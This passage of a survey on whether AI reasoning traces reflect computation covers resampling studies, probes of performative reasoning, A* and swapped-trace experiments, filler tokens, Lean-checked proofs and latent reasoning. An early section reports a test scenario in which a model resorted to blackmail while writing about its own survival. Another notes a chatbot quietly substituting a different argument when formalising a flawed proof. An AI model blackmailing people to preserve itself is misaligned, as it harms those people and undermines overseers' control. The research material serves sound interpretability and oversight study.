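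Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts had almost no effect on how often the model went ahead with the behaviour. When the researchers instead sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the behaviour stopped entirely. A weak response to an artificial edit is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its reasoning chain. The sampled sentences may also have contained more than the intended meaning, such as a specific alternative plan, so naturalness may not explain the whole difference.

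Removing a sentence may not remove its point, because the model may make the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until an idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The written statements about survival therefore probably didn't cause the blackmail, although the experiment can't exclude a similar motive that the model never wrote down.

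In some chains, no single sentence determines the answer. The researchers took chains in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it and moved their opening sentences, a few more each time, into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more sentences were included. Du and colleagues' search for sudden jumps would describe such a chain poorly.

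### Writing on after the answer is predictable

In other chains, the answer hardly changes because the model could have given it at the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a chain performative if it still reads like deliberation when the model is already strongly confident of its answer. They studied DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science problems that take several steps.

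Three methods were used to predict the model's final answer at each point in a chain. The first was to interrupt the model and force it to answer. The second was to give the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to identify the option the text favoured, if any, without solving the question. The third was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines the tokens' activations and predicts one of the four options. Across all positions in R1's chains on MMLU-Redux, this probe was right 88% of the time. An ordinary linear probe on a single token was right 32% of the time, little better than chance.

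On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. The researchers summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise, averaged over the chain. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the benchmarks, with 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

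One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer over 90% from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer based on Python 2, then switched when R1 wrote about the difference between the versions.

These results establish that the answer was available before the text revealed it. It is less certain that the model had finished thinking. R1 gets most questions of this kind right, so anyone who knew the correct option could usually predict its answer, and the reader had instructions not to try. The later text may also be a check that seldom finds an error. To rule out that the probe was solving the questions itself, Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, and it performed at chance. But no probe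 could predict random labels on new questions, so this control is weak. The forced answers are better evidence because the model itself produces them.

A probe may detect information that the model isn't using. In the true-or-false expressions, Chun and colleagues found that probes could still read an intermediate result long after the model had computed it. They also measured how cleanly the activations for "true" and "false" separated geometrically. This separation peaked just before the model wrote the result, then fell until the model needed the result again.

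Some of the text does reflect changes inside the model. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence in R1's answer began at 90% or more and never dropped below that. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts made up 2.0% of the steps in these chains and 4.5% in the other chains. This difference supports a connection between such steps and real uncertainty, but not the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. They also did not reliably come just before or after a shift.

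To measure how much the remaining text contributed to accuracy, the researchers then stopped R1 as soon as the probe was sufficiently confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, much of the text came after the point where it usually affected the result, but the small loss of accuracy means that some of the discarded steps would have corrected a wrong answer.

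## Transformers trained to write out A* search

A chain of thought in ordinary language is hard to check because no exact rule determines whether a sentence such as "the error might be in the coordinates" is useful. Some researchers have therefore trained transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm, which a program can check one by one. They often use A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path between two points.

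### A* on a small maze

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet examined and a closed list of cells it has examined. At each step it examines the open cell $n$ with the lowest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the number still to go. In a grid, $h$ is usually the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. This estimate is never too high, so the first path that A* completes is a shortest one.

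_Beyond A*_ (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 3×3 maze with the start at (0, 2), the goal at (1, 0) and a wall at (1, 2). Each operation takes five tokens: "create" or "close", the cell's two coordinates, and its values of $g$ and $h$.

| Tokens | Operation | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| `create 0 2 c0 c3` | Put the start on the open list | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| `close 0 2 c0 c3` | Examine the start | 3 |
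| `create 0 1 c1 c2` | Add its only free neighbour | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| `close 0 1 c1 c2` | Examine that cell | 3 |
| `create 0 0 c2 c1` | Add one new neighbour | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| `create 1 1 c2 c1` | Add the other | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| `close 0 0 c2 c1` | Break the tie and examine (0, 0) | 3 |
| `create 1 0 c3 c0` | Add the goal | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| `close 1 0 c3 c0` | Reach the goal | 3 |

The plan comes after the trace and lists the cells on the path: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). A step away from the goal would score worse. For example, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) would give 3 + 2 = 5, so A* would expand (2, 1) only when no other available cell had a lower score.

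### Learning from records of search

Lehnert and colleagues, at Meta, trained transformers from scratch to read a maze and write the A* trace followed by the plan, and compared them with models that wrote only the plan. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the models that wrote traces did much better, although their outputs were about ten times as long. In one version, A* always broke ties the same way, so each maze had only one correct trace. The models reproduced this trace, thousands of tokens long, without error on more than 90% of test mazes.

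The researchers then trained models on Sokoban puzzles. Of two models with 45 million parameters, the one that wrote only the plan solved 86.8% of test puzzles optimally, and the one that also wrote the trace solved 90.8%. They had the second model write 32 traces for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on the traces they kept. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally with traces 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

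Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer discovered a more efficient way to search, but this follows only if its shorter traces still described a search. The procedure selected traces that were short and gave a correct plan, but it did not require every step to be legal. The traces were also not essential, since a model with 757 million parameters solved 92.2% of the puzzles optimally without them.

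*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. One training trace for this problem goes through more than two dozen other operations before reaching a different solution, 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

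One model was trained on 500,000 search records from 12 simple strategies, and only 57% of the records reached the target. It solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for a model trained only on direct solutions, so records of failed attempts and backtracking were more useful than clean answers. Its traces contained about two arithmetic errors each on average. After more training that rewarded correct solutions, the models solved about 36% of a set of problems that the original strategies had failed to solve.

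Gandhi and colleagues count a Countdown problem as solved if the trace contains a correct route to the target, so the solution is part of the search. The maze models write the plan separately, after the trace, so they could in principle produce the plan without using the trace.

### Replaying the trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the plan and the trace are connected. They wrote a program that replays a trace, updates the two lists after each operation and stops at the first illegal one. In the small maze above, it would reject `create 1 2 c1 c2` because that cell is a wall, and it would reject `close 1 1 c2 c1` if no earlier line had created the cell. It also rejects malformed text, a trace that never reaches the goal, and a plan that differs from the path the trace found. Its listed errors do not include examining a cell whose $f$ is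 not the lowest, so a trace can pass without following the rule that makes A* efficient.

The researchers trained two models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells with correct traces and plans. One model's mazes were made by Wilson's algorithm and had no loops, so there was only one direct route between any two cells, while the other's had randomly placed walls, like those in the Searchformer study. The researchers then tested both models on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds.

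On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a fully valid trace. On new random-wall mazes, the random-wall model found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths followed a valid trace. Validity fell as mazes became harder. The researchers trained another model on problems with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on problems that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. It solved 16.2% of these, and 51.8% of its correct plans had valid traces.

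Correct solutions and valid traces appear to be correlated in Valmeekam and colleagues' results, although the paper describes a "pronounced lack of correlation" between them. Across all five kinds of maze, the figures imply that the Wilson model's plan was correct after more than 95% of valid traces and fewer than 5% of invalid ones. The correlation is partly automatic, since a trace counts as valid only if the plan matches it. Unfamiliar mazes may also contribute by causing errors in both the trace and the plan.

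The standard is also strict, because one wrong operation invalidates the whole trace. A trace of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the share of fully valid traces would be

$$0.999^{800} \approx 45\%$$

A model could therefore imitate A* almost perfectly at each step and still fail the test more than half the time. But a correct plan after an invalid trace shows that the model can reach the answer without writing out a complete, correct derivation.

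### Traces from the wrong maze

In the more surprising experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze and its correct plan came with a record of A* searching a different maze. The table gives the share of correct plans on each kind of test maze. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the drunkard's walk produces open caves.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
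|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others on most mazes without loops and much better on caves and random walls. The random-wall result held with different random starting parameters and different shuffles of the traces. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as that share neared 100%. This led them to suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

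Several explanations are possible. A swapped trace still shows legal moves between neighbouring cells, so a model may learn from it what paths look like. Its tokens also give the network more positions at which to compute. And a model trained on correct traces has to write a new kind of trace for an unfamiliar maze, and may make errors in doing so, while a model trained on swapped traces can write the same sort of trace for any maze. Malformed text was the first error in 31–36% of traces from models trained on correct traces, but in only 4–10% of those from models trained on swapped ones.

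This experiment compares two separately trained models. It shows that a model can learn to plan without a relevant trace, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores the ones it writes. Testing that would require editing a trace partway through and seeing whether the plan changed, as researchers have done with language models' chains of thought.

### Dots instead of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the intermediate text with filler tokens, in this case rows of dots. Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the digits of the last three numbers add up to 10 in both positions. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a small four-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy with the dots.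 Without them, a version trained for five times as long reached only 66%, which is near chance.

The network can use each dot's position to add one pair of numbers, then look in the next layer for a third number that completes the sum. It can do this for all pairs at once. Pfau and colleagues extend an earlier proof to show that dots don't let transformers solve the kinds of problem that require longer and longer serial computation.

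The model learned this method from a mix of training examples. Half spelled out the sums of the pairs, and the other half had dots in their place. Training on dots alone gave about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than answering immediately. Examples in which each written step depended on the result of an earlier one, as in most human reasoning, didn't help either.

The model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 gained nothing from rows of dots, but newer models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using prompts with five examples that contained filler. On a task that required recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-hop question about the position of a letter,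 filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help, which would be expected if the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

### The case against reading the text as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating the tokens before an answer as a record of reasoning. Their group at Arizona State University also ran the swapped-trace experiment. They point out that training for models such as DeepSeek R1 typically rewards a correct final answer, so it reinforces whatever text preceded it, valid or not. The text may resemble a person's written reasoning because the model learned from human writing, even if the model's computation is nothing like human reasoning. They prefer to view the tokens as additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely and need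 not mean anything to a person.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite further experiments with language models already trained on ordinary text. In one, their group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, pairing correct answers with either correct or incorrect intermediate steps. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. In another study, R1's traces were the most useful for training another model, but human participants rated them the least interpretable. A third study found that people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw the trace or a summary of it. They therefore recommend checking the solution itself instead of using the trace to decide whether to trust it.

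They also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. The Wilson model's trace length had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the real A* search on Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on mazes with random walls. On 100 empty grids, where A* needs hardly any search, the model solved five and often wrote until it ran out of space, so its long traces indicated that a problem was unfamiliar rather than difficult.

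They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance and that some passages may have a human meaning, but they think users cannot rely on that meaning. They make an exception for requests to outside tools, which must have a meaning outside the model. They do not object to studying how the tokens help the model, as Bogdan and colleagues did by resampling sentences.

### From mazes to reasoning models

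The argument from maze models to large reasoning models is limited because the two are trained differently. The maze models learned only from the traces supplied to them, so a model trained on swapped traces never saw "close" used in a way that fitted its maze. Before a large model is rewarded for correct answers, it learns from human text, in which the steps of a calculation usually lead to its result.

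Valmeekam and colleagues' test with a pretrained model weakens their case. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written in English. They consider the results largely consistent with those from the small models because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original Qwen3-8B, which solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes. However, training on plans alone improved it just as much. On depth-first mazes, the model scored 78.2% when trained on plans alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct traces. On the three kinds of maze without loops, every correct plan from the model trained on correct traces came with a valid trace. Training on plans alone did best only in the caves, where it scored 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones.

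Qwen3-8B also solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after training on plans alone, so it did not need to write out a search for them, though the researchers note that it may have seen mazes before. Replacing the search with irrelevant text can therefore do little harm on this task, but such text could not replace the intermediate work on a problem that needs more serial steps than the network has layers.

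Two other studies distinguish the intermediate results in a chain of thought from its wording. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained models on multiplication and similar problems and found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chain made little difference to performance. On multiplication of two five-digit numbers, models did even better when a single artificial token stood for each intermediate number. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next. It cautions investigators against assuming that the tokens have their ordinary English meaning. On this view, the computation may depend on a number in the chain but not on the "aha" before it.

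The maze experiments most closely resemble the training of large reasoning models when they use reinforcement learning. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further by rewarding only correct plans. On random-wall mazes, the model that had learned from correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the Wilson model, trace validity on Wilson mazes rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Rewarding only answers can therefore make written steps less valid even when a model starts from correct ones, but it doesn't always do so.

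## Proofs checked by machine

The maze models could write an invalid search trace and still give a correct plan. In a formal proof, the trace is the answer, so one invalid step makes the whole proof fail.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses a neural network and a tree search to look for machine-checkable proofs. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs.

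### A short proof in Lean

Lean users normally build a proof out of tactics, which are commands that either prove the current goal or replace it with simpler ones. The following proof shows that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "implies".

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

| Line | What Lean does | Left to prove |
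|---|---|---|
| `theorem swap ...` | Checks that the statement is well formed | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intro h` | Assumes P ∧ Q and names the assumption `h` | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal into its two halves | Q, then P |
| `exact h.right` | Confirms that the right half of `h` proves Q | P |
| `exact h.left` | Confirms that the left half of `h` proves P | Nothing |

As the tactics run, Lean assembles a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument. Here it amounts to `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that takes a proof of P ∧ Q and returns its halves in the opposite order. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks that this term proves the theorem. If the last two lines were swapped, Lean would stop at the first of them, because `h.left` proves P and the goal is Q. Whatever tactics a neural network proposes, Lean will not accept an invalid proof as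 long as the kernel is sound.

An author can bypass the kernel's check in two ways, by writing `sorry` in place of a missing step or by adding an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. AlphaProof's search uses a temporary axiom to switch from proving a statement to disproving it, and anyone who kept that axiom could prove anything. Hubert and colleagues therefore run every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirm that the proof relies only on Lean's three built-in axioms.

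### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goals and assumptions as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search, adapted from AlphaZero's, tries the tactics in Lean and discards those that fail. A branch that leaves nothing to prove is a finished proof, whereas most values in a chess tree are estimates. When a tactic such as `constructor` splits a goal, the search rates the goal by its hardest part, because every part needs a proof.

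AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. It then practised on some 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. For each statement, AlphaProof tried to find a proof or a disproof, and it learned from whether Lean accepted the attempt. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after it receives the problem. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and the network learns from attempting them.

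The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024, AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of this extra training, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. Only five contestants solved problem 6. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. The combined 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave AlphaProof's three solutions full marks under the competition's rules.

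AlphaProof solved 33.2% of 258 earlier Olympiad problems with an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% with the equivalent of 500 days on one chip.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, not the original problem. Take the claim that if a whole number $n$ satisfies $n - 5 = 0$, then $n$ is 5. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5$ equals 0. A translator who declares $n$ as a natural number therefore turns a true statement into a false one, and AlphaProof could correctly disprove the false version.

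A contradictory assumption is more dangerous. A translator might write "let $a$ and $b$ be positive whole numbers with $a + b = 1$". No such numbers exist, so every conclusion follows from the assumption, including that 0 equals 1, and the kernel would accept the proof. Hubert and colleagues found errors of both kinds in miniF2F, a public collection of formal competition problems, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof on it.

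AlphaProof's translation model produced a correct formal statement for 60% of 50 Olympiad problems, according to a panel of about three Lean experts. The rate was 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. This was good enough for training because a wrong translation is still a well-formed problem that AlphaProof can prove or disprove. For the competition, human experts wrote the formal statements. Problem 5 was so awkward to express that they failed to formalize it on the first day.

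### What the finished proof omits

A proof from AlphaProof contains only tactics that worked. Problems 1, 2 and 6 each required contestants to find an answer before proving it. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested 500 candidate answers per problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. The published proofs start from the correct answer and omit both the rejected candidates and the variants that the network had trained on.

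AlphaProof's finished proof leaves out the search that produced it. This does not make the proof unfaithful, because it is not presented as a history of its discovery, and it would mislead only someone who read it as one. To learn how AlphaProof found a proof, an investigator would need the search tree and the list of variants, and would still not know why the network proposed one tactic before another. Training also rewards AlphaProof for short proofs, which discourages detours that might have shown a reader what the difficulty was.

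Valid steps can also be uninformative. Hubert and colleagues prove the theorem about P and Q with `intro P Q h; simp [h]`, where `simp` makes Lean simplify the goal automatically. The kernel still receives a complete proof term, but a person reading the tactics no longer sees P and Q being swapped.

### A proof of nearly 200 terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that no such division exists. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

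They turned the question into a logical formula. A variable $x_n$ is true if $n$ belongs to the first group and false if it belongs to the second. Each triple contributes two conditions, or clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \quad \text{and} \quad (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5)$$

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first clause puts at least one of the numbers in the first group, and the second puts at least one in the other. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy all the clauses at once. The researchers split the search into many separate cases and ran it on 800 processor cores for about two days, and it found that no such values exist.

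A solution would have been easy to check by substituting the values. To show that there is none, the solver has to supply a proof, which is a long list of further clauses. A smaller formula shows how the checking works:

$$(a \lor b), \quad (a \lor \lnot b), \quad (\lnot a \lor b), \quad (\lnot a \lor \lnot b)$$

Suppose the first line of the proof is the clause $a$. The checker assumes that $a$ is false. The first clause forces $b$ to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the checker accepts $a$ and adds it to the formula. The next line is the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction. With $a$ true, the third clause forces $b$ to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so the checker accepts this line too and the proof is complete. The format that Heule and colleagues used, DRAT, also allows clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot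 make a solvable formula unsolvable.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek's 2016 computer proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading a million characters a day would need more than 500,000 years to finish it. The researchers published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can rebuild the full proof and check it.

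The checker is also a program, so it may contain mistakes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) addressed this with a checker that had been formally proved correct. The study generated the triples proof again with another solver and converted it into a more detailed format, in which it took up 389 terabytes. The verified checker took 12 minutes to confirm that a million cases covered every possibility, and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each case was impossible. Solving the cases again had taken 508 days, so checking the proof took about five times as long as finding it. The result still depends on whether the formula correctly expresses the question about triples, which a person can check by reading the short rule that generates the clauses.

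In one respect, this unreadable proof is a better record than AlphaProof's of how a program reached its answer. A SAT solver writes out clauses as it derives them, so the file follows much of the actual computation, although it omits the rules of thumb the solver used to choose what to try next. But nobody can extract from the file an explanation of why the division fails at 7,825 that would fit on a page.

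### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, and each family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs.

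OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, clarify conditions or correct statements, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* describes. Readers can repeatedly miss a sign error in a prose proof, but a proof checker will normally reject a formal proof that contains one.

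About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in October. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November, though it may have repeated the earlier count. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. Anyone with a computer can recheck the formal proofs, but experts still have to decide whether each formal statement matches the claim, whether the result is new and whether it matters.

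The others are comparable to unrefereed papers. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The most famous claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that mathematicians had not confirmed them and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

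OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, and no prompts. Mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

The missing history matters for credit as well as for interpretability. Experts told Scientific American that two results in an earlier OpenAI collection used existing ideas without properly citing them. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in its September 2026 solution. OpenAI denied this. A Lean proof cannot settle such a dispute, because the kernel would accept it wherever the ideas came from.

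### When the paper and the Lean code differ

OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes solution as a paper accompanied by a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why the Lean proof does not confirm the paper, though many readers would assume it does.

The researchers started with a simple theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, which is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factored it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 instead of 1 at $x = 0$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it even though the original proof was wrong.

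This happens because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel tests only whether the code proves the theorem. If the original argument has a gap, the model's surest way to get its code accepted is to find another argument.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the solution $N^{-1}F$ of an equation in terms of its input $F$. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give

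$$\text{paper: } \lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \le C_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \le K_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+5}}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_{C^m}$ is the largest size of a function and its derivatives up to order $m$. To control $m$ derivatives of the solution, the paper needs $m + 4$ derivatives of the input and the Lean code needs $m + 5$. The Lean result is therefore weaker and does not establish the paper's lemma. For another bound, on pressure, both the formula and the method of proof differ.

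Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. The Lean proof passes as a whole, so it did not need the stronger lemma. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is secure, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method is reading a proof that no machine has checked.

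### Making formal proofs readable

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the need for checking, because the new text would itself have to be checked against the code. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This limit applies to any method that must work for every text. A person can still compare one paper with its code, as they did, though they found the work delicate and slow.

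Other systems write the explanation and the proof together. Hubert and colleagues mention Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover, which alternate natural language with Lean code, and an earlier method that uses an informal proof to guide the formal one. A reader can then see which sentence belongs to which step. But the kernel checks only the code, so the sentences may misdescribe it, just as a chain of thought may misdescribe a computation.

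A more modest aim is to match only the intermediate results. If every lemma in a paper has a Lean counterpart with the same meaning, and the Lean proof derives the theorem from those lemmas, the paper's outline is sound even where the details differ. A reader then compares a list of statements instead of thousands of lines of code. This comparison would have exposed the fourth and fifth derivatives in the Navier–Stokes lemma.

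People still do much of the work of making these proofs understandable. OpenAI had someone edit the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function for readability, and has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on major results. The reactions show why this is needed. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

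### Why most tasks have no such checker

A checker of this kind needs a precise statement of the goal and a complete set of rules for reaching it. Software can sometimes meet both conditions, since a programming language has exact rules and engineers can write down what a program should do. Experts have used such a checker to prove that CompCert, a C compiler, translates programs correctly, though the proof took a great deal of work.

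Even within mathematics, the conditions often fail. When DeepMind built AlphaProof, Lean's library lacked so many concepts from Olympiad geometry that the researchers could not state many of the problems. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary prose and under the contestants' time limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The answers needed no translation into Lean, but OpenAI had to find former medallists to grade them. In *Our First Proof submissions*, which covers ten research-level problems, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

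In medicine or law, the first difficulty is establishing the premises. A program could verify that a drug dose follows from a patient's weight, kidney function and a published formula, but not that the nurse recorded the right weight, that the formula suits this patient, or that the drug is the right one. Doctors are most likely to disagree on these points, and no list of axioms settles them.

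## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

Proof checkers and readers of a chain of thought both need written steps, but some researchers train language models to work through a problem without writing any. In this approach, called latent reasoning, the intermediate results stay in the model's activations until it writes the answer. The main motive is speed, since many words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent. Another is that a model reasoning in words has to commit to one word at a time, while a vector (a list of numbers) might hold several possibilities at once.

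### How Coconut and CODI work

A language model normally has to pick a token before it starts the next forward pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips this step during latent reasoning. A marker after the question switches the model to latent mode, in which it feeds its last activation straight back as the next input for a fixed number of steps $K$. A second marker switches it back to ordinary writing, and it gives the answer.

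If $x$ is the question, $F$ is one pass through the model and $e_1, \dots, e_t$ are the vectors it has fed back so far, each latent step computes

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the final layer's activation at the last position. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the activation unchanged.

Training starts from written solutions and removes them step by step. Take a problem with the solution 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The model first learns to write all three steps. In the next stage, one or more latent vectors replace the first step, and the model has to write the other two. Further stages replace the second step and then the third. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at stage $k$, which training tries to reduce, as

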